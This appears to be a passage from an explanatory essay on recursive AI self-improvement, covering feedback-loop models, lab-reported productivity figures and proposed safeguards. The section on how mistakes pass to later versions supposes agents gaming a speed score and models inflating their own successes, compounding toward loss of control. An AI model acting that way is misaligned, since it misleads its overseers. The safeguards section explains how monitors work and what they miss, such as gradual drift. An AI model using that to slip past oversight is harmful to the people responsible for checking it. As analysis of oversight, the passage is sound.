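With r = 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, which add up to 20. With r = 0.9 the total is 100, and with r = 0.95 it is 200, so a small error in estimating r has a large effect on the total when r is close to 1. At r = 1, every round adds another 10 points and the total grows without limit. At r = 1.1, the total passes 150 after ten rounds and 570 after twenty.

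Even this falls short of an intelligence explosion, which Cunningham and colleagues define as AI capabilities going to infinity in a finite time. If every round takes six months, r = 1.1 gives exponential growth, like compound interest. An explosion could happen if the rounds also got shorter. If the first took twelve months, the second six, the third three, and so on, infinitely many rounds would fit into two years. No laboratory could keep halving the length of a round, because an experiment takes some minimum time to run.

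The more realistic possibility is what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress even if the number of researchers, the supply of chips and other outside inputs stay the same.

The model's biggest simplification is that r never changes. Researchers tend to solve easier problems first, so r may fall over time. Suppose it starts at 1.2 and drops by 0.1 each round. The gains then rise from 10 to 13.2 by the third round, stay there for one more round and shrink after that, for a total of about 84. Someone who saw only the first three rounds might expect the gains to keep growing.

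The model also has no place for computing power or for the time that experiments take. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds some of what is missing. The counterpart of r is a "reproduction number", like the one for an epidemic:

R = χa / σ

Here a is how much a small rise in AI capability would boost research productivity if none of the benefit were lost. The share of that benefit that survives testing, review and training and reaches the next system is χ, between 0 and 1, and σ is how quickly research gets harder as capability rises. An improvement's effect grows from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1. With a = 3, σ = 1 and χ = 0.4, R is 1.2. If human reviewers then fall behind and χ drops to 0.3, R falls to 0.9, even though the AI is as capable as before.

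In the basic version of this model, hiring more researchers or buying more chips speeds up progress without changing R. Rapid progress therefore doesn't prove that AI is driving it. Ordinary-looking progress doesn't prove that R is below 1 either, because a loop whose R has just passed 1 may look ordinary for some time.

Delay also limits how fast improvements can compound. If R is 1.2 and an improvement takes six months to lead to better research tools, its effect can grow by at most 20% per cycle, or 44% a year, no matter how many experiments run in parallel.

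Laboratories also learn from one another. If two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 on their own, and each passes on gains worth 0.4 to the other through papers, software and staff who change jobs, their combined R is 1.1. Burtsev concludes that an industry could pass the threshold even if no single company had. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the model can help researchers decide what to look for, but they can't yet use it to judge where the industry stands.

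### From a scaffold to a laboratory

A laboratory that trains models can change everything a self-editing agent can, and a good deal more.

| Part of the loop | Self-editing agent | AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Data and training | Fixed | New data, new training methods and new weights |
| Experiments | Runs on a few dozen tasks, often within hours | Trial training runs that can take a great deal of computing power |
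| Evaluation | Usually a benchmark that people chose | Many benchmarks, internal use, safety tests and researchers' judgment |
| Choice of direction | Set by people in advance | Open to change as results come in |

The laboratory can replace the underlying model, so it avoids the limit that a fixed model may impose on an agent. But its rounds are slower and far more expensive than those of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which went through 80 versions in two weeks. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If AI agents came up with ideas ten times as fast, most of those ideas would have to wait for chips to test them on.

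The smaller loop feeds into the larger one, because laboratories use coding agents to build their models. Suppose writing code takes up half of a research team's time, and a better agent does it ten times as fast. The team then finishes a project in 55% of the original time, so it is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time at all, the team would be only twice as fast, because the rest of the work would take as long as before. Computer scientists call this limit on the overall speedup Amdahl's law.

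Little published research covers this larger loop. Chen and colleagues collected 1,250 papers, of which 139 are about AI systems that do AI research and 393 are about agents that improve while in use. They add that outsiders can observe the most advanced work only through what companies choose to publish.

### What the laboratories report

Anthropic's 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* has the most detailed figures. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code and not their value.

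In March, Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then a new model, as without any AI. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower. People are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and the respondents were judging their employer's product.

Tests with a fixed goal show the steepest improvement. In one, Claude gets code that trains a small model and has to make it run faster without failing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and real training runs would speed up far less. The task also suits an AI agent particularly well because every attempt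 can be timed and tested within minutes.

Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents an open research problem: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success was measured by how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' method also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

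Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic's researchers found 129 moments in real work sessions where a person had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked various models what they would have done at that point. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged the answers. It preferred the model's suggestion to the person's choice in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and in 64% for Mythos Preview. At 127 other moments, where the person had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude can often suggest a better route when a researcher has gone wrong, but it doesn't yet choose better than researchers overall.

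In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no human involvement). At level 4, where AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that work at this level rose from less than 1% of the total in February to 26% in August. Over 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, meaning that AI at least did large parts of it under close direction. None of the areas measured had reached level 5.

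Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic derived the index from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that AI systems may end up judging work that AI systems did.

A bigger problem for this question is that the index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If AI completely took over 26% of a team's work and left the rest as it was, the team would be about 1.35 times as fast. Claude probably speeds up much of the rest too, but we can't tell from the index by how much.

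In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power going to internal use of coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research. The figure does show that OpenAI is committing heavily to such help, but it measures the computing power used, not the value of the results. And a hundredfold rise from a tiny share may still leave a small share.

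Evidence from outside these two companies points to smaller gains. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, in which technical workers estimated their own productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times. In 2025, Becker and colleagues found that AI tools made experienced open-source programmers less productive, though those tools are now well out of date. On benchmarks of AI research, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but rarely passed complex debugging tasks.

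### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether AI progress has reached self-sustaining acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and trace how a gain in capability leads to further gains. A more capable model makes research more productive, which leads to more efficient algorithms. Training a model to a given level then takes less computing power, which allows a more capable model.

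They estimate the last two steps from past trends. They assume that 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms 1% more efficient, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. Tripling efficiency raises the index by about seven points, so the loop sustains itself if each extra point makes research about 15% more productive. That gain would make algorithms about 15% more efficient, which would add roughly one more point.

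The first step has the least data. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers more productive. If Anthropic's staff are right that they now produce four times as much, productivity has risen by about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). So the authors conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

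In the simple model, r is about 0.56, meaning each extra point leads to a little over half a point more. Feedback of that strength would multiply an outside gain by about 2.3. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold over those 16 points.

This calculation is useful, but its result is sensitive to its inputs. If the true productivity gain is twofold, the top of the range in METR's survey, r is only 0.28. But r could also be higher. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting improvements at every stage of building a model. Using that figure instead of threefold, with the other original inputs unchanged, gives an r of about 1.2, which is over the threshold. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, which would lower r. Nobody outside the laboratories has the data to determine which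 figures are right.

Even if r passed 1, the acceleration might stay narrow. AI systems could get rapidly better at optimising algorithms, where results can be tested quickly, without getting much better at work that is hard to check. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is more likely than broad acceleration in the near term.

Progress could also come in a spurt and then stall. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient reduces the total computing power needed to 55% of the original. Making it infinitely efficient reduces the total to 50%, and any further reduction requires someone to improve the other process.

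Two of the paper's authors, in a note about it for METR (2026), consider ways an acceleration could fizzle out, such as shortages of data or chips. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. This is consistent with the calculation, which describes only the past two years.

People who seem to disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun may be using different definitions. Some count any feedback from AI to AI development, and by that standard it has clearly begun. Others require faster-than-exponential growth, or a system that develops its successor entirely by itself. Anthropic uses the last definition and says this has not happened yet.

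Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that a model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Experts whom METR consulted in August 2025 gave a median chance of 20% that the growth rate of effective compute (computing power combined with algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because a model could train its successor without speeding up progress. It might only do the work as well as the people it replaced, or have to wait for the same chips.

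Anthropic's essay considers three futures: progress may stall, AI may do most of the development while people choose the direction, or AI may take over development completely. The company thinks the evidence points to the second and considers a stall unlikely, since none of the trends it measures has started to bend. That isn't strong evidence, because in the earlier example, where r fell by 0.1 each round, the first three rounds showed no bend either. Anthropic's better argument is that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Agents are already good at this kind of work, so they could speed up research a great deal even without brilliant ideas.

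Sceptics put more weight on bottlenecks outside the model. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a newsletter essay, argues that these are structural and don't disappear because model development speeds up. Some are political. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But more capable models also bring in money for more chips, so economic growth can ease some bottlenecks while others remain.

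### How mistakes pass to later versions

Errors are a concern as well as speed. *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), a personal blog post that shares its title with Anthropic's essay, calls the loop "a channel for error". When an agent edits itself, a mistake it introduces becomes part of the system that makes the next edit, which usually doesn't happen when a person writes software.

Mistakes survive testing if they don't lower the score. Suppose the spreadsheet agent's scaffold makes it list every row it could not read, and a new version drops the list. The cleaned files are the same as before, but the agent finishes sooner. If the score rewards speed, it goes up and the change stays. Every later version then starts without the list, and nothing in the record of failures will prompt an agent to restore it. The analyst may not notice the problem until a customer's order goes missing.

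Even a low error rate adds up over many versions. If each new version has a 2% chance of picking up a harmful change that nobody notices, and nothing removes such changes later, the chance of having at least one after 50 versions is 64%. A check that catches nine out of ten of these changes reduces this to about 10%. But if the loop speeds up and produces 500 versions, the chance rises back to 63%. A faster loop therefore needs better checks to stay as safe.

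The same thing could happen when models help to train their successors. If a model that is slightly too ready to call its own work a success selects the training examples for the next model, that model would learn from more false successes and might accept them even more readily. Anthropic warns that the rare cases of misalignment in today's models, where they behave in ways their developers didn't intend, could compound in this way, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. The company presents this as one of several possibilities. Another is that well-behaved models find better ways to keep their successors safe, or decide to stop if they can't.

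People may lose track of the changes that self-improving agents make. Group-Evolving Agents added 9,663 lines to its scaffold in 30 rounds, which one person could still read in a few days. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become a bottleneck. Reviewers may also read a change without seeing its effect, because a harmless-looking edit to a prompt may alter a model's behaviour in ways that nobody can predict from the words.

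### What the proposed safeguards cover

One answer is to monitor the agents with software. In August, about 30,000 agents were running on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. An automatic monitor checks every action before it happens, and that month it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system checks records afterwards. Each week it flags about 100,000 for further automatic review, and roughly 50 of the most serious cases go to people. Business Today reports that one or two records in a thousand are flagged. If so, people see about one record in every one to two million through this route, although they also supervise and review work in other ways.

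These figures measure how often the monitor intervenes, but they don't show how many harmful actions it misses. Measuring that requires planting harmful actions and counting how many get through. Monitoring also works best against actions that are harmful in themselves, such as breaking into another system. Gradual drift through individually acceptable edits is harder to catch, though Mint reports that Anthropic designed its system with gradual changes in mind too.

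Automatic code review helps with ordinary mistakes, but it misses many bugs. When Anthropic ran its reviewer over old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. If the reviewer is a version of the model that wrote the code, it may also miss the same errors the model did, just as the tests an agent writes can repeat a misunderstanding in its program.

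Outside evaluators could provide a more independent check. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to let several organisations place evaluators inside the company, with access comparable to its employees'. They could check the company's figures and look for problems it has missed. But they would face the same volume of work as the company's own reviewers, and they couldn't examine companies that hadn't invited them in.

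METR and Cunningham et al. want the laboratories to publish more data, including how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide their research spending and what share of technical advances comes from AI. These data would make it much easier to tell whether r is approaching 1 and would give early warning of an acceleration, but they would not protect against an inherited mistake.

The most drastic proposal is to slow down. Anthropic says it would expect to slow or pause development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It says this is difficult because several laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for government regulation and a broader slowdown, but that President Trump rejected new rules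 and dismissed fears about the technology as "a hoax". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia argued that companies would set a safe pace themselves.

A pause in training would also miss the agents that most self-editing experiments have studied, because they need no training run, only access to an existing model and some computing time. Running SICA, a coding agent that edits its own codebase, for 15 rounds cost about $7,000. A fixed model may well limit how capable such an agent can become, but the agent can still pass on a mistake from one version to the next, and it can do so on a computer that no laboratory monitors.
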